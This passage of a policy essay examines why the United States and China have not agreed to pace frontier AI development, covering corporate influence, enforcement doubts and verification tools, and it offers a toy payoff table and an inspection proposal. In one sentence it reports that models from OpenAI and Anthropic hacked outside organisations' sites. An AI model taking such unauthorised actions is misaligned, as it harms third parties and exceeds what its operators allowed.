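The third explanation is that companies and ministries prevent agreements that national leaders might otherwise accept. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American talk of an AI race to 2017, when China published a national AI plan and a defence contractor sponsored an article about it in The Atlantic. It argues that this talk may misrepresent China's priorities and has undermined cooperation. If so, companies are partly responsible for the political climate, but this doesn't show that they blocked a particular agreement.

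The leading companies, however, have recently supported coordination. In 2026 Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also backed coordination to slow development, according to the Center for American Progress. Supporting coordination in principle requires little of a company, though. A better test of its commitment would be whether it admitted foreign inspectors when asked, or lobbied for exemptions. As for ministries, American archives show that the Joint Chiefs raised concerns in 1963, but there is no comparable record of what China's army or security services now advise.

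The fourth explanation is that governments doubt anyone would punish a violation. By the earlier formula for deterrence, even certain detection won't deter a state that expects no penalty for cheating and can keep part of its gain. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Germany between the world wars. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to enforce it.

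Russia's banned 9M729 missile is a more recent example. The United States detected it and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but still had no good response. Protests and sanctions did not make Russia give up the missile, and when the United States left the treaty in 2019, Russia was also freed from its limits.

Enforcement would be harder still if the suspected state were a superpower. Smaller states would hesitate to impose sanctions on a great power or use force against it, as Carnegie Endowment (2010) noted when considering a ban on nuclear weapons. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would be the only country able to punish the other severely. This explanation overlaps with the fear of secret cheating, because a state worries more about a hidden violation if it could do nothing after finding it. But the two concerns lead to different demands in negotiations. A state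 worried mainly about detection will ask for inspectors, while one worried about enforcement will want automatic penalties or the right to resume its own programme at once.

### Tools first or interests first

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. They asked for American support for pacing tools, which implies that governments can't seriously consider an agreement until they have some way of checking it.

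Fist, Khan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about preparation in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are less sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile either way. These include speeding up the development of verification technology "to enable agreements between mutually distrustful parties" and using diplomacy to keep the option of cooperation open. They argue that without preparation now, their preferred form of pacing would be impossible later.

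That form would first set a threshold for when AI systems that do AI research become dangerous. If developers crossed it, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing models. This would probably slow useful applications less than a general cap on training. But rivals would find it hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge what research a laboratory was doing.

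Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. A larger lead might make China more willing to accept American terms, but it might equally confirm the suspicion that the terms are meant to keep China behind.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger is among those who think interests must change first. He argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) that both sides have to be open to making a nuclear agreement before anyone asks how to enforce it, and that they currently aren't. In his account, leaders don't feel how bad failure would be, because nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis has shown it as vividly. They also fear that seeming eager will lead the other side to demand concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine.

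Weisiger doubts that a crisis would reliably make governments more open to arms control. In 1983 Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as possible preparation for an attack, but he finds it far from obvious that the scare had that effect. A serious crisis might even persuade one side that threats work.

AI has already caused some smaller shocks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations' sites. Two months later the American and Chinese governments had an incident channel, which suggests that visible harm can change what governments want. But the two governments had already agreed in May to begin a dialogue, so the incidents can't be the only cause. Neither government proposed inspections in response.

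Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible for now, but that the two presidents didn't need one. They could create room for further work by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries. On this view, a declaration without verification would be a useful start, though it would give neither side much protection against a determined cheat.

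The earlier example of a race for a prize worth 100 shows where better verification could matter. Suppose the race also carries some risk of a disaster that would leave neither side with the prize, and that an agreement would avoid it. The leader then has to compare 50 under equal limits with what it expects from racing:

| Risk of disaster the leader expects | Leader's value from racing | Gain from equal limits |
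|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | −12 |
| 30% | 46 | 4 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 |

Suppose too that hidden cheating and lost secrets would give the leader an expected loss of 5 under an agreement. At a 10% risk it would refuse even if better tools reduced that loss to zero. At 50% it would accept despite the loss. The tools would change its decision only at 30%, where reducing the loss from 5 to 2 would lead it to accept. The two fears therefore matter most to a government that is already close to wanting an agreement, and Daley's statement that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint is compatible with the hopes of those who want to build the tools.

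Sacks's view that the risks are manageable and Trump's emphasis on American leadership suggest that Washington is still nearer the first row. If so, better tools alone would probably not change its answer today. But Washington could come to see the danger as greater within months, while many of the tools need years of research. If the tools' developers waited for political interest before starting, that interest might fade before the tools were ready.

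Governments could run a small test of their own explanations by inviting each other to inspect one civilian data centre under agreed limits. A state that feared cheating would gain some experience of detecting it, and a state that feared leakage could choose a building with few secrets. Refusing even this would suggest other motives, though not conclusively, because a government might worry that the first visit would set a precedent. Its counter-offer would be better evidence of its motives. A government that proposed a different building or a smaller team would probably still be worried about its secrets, while one that first demanded an end to chip controls would be bargaining over something else.
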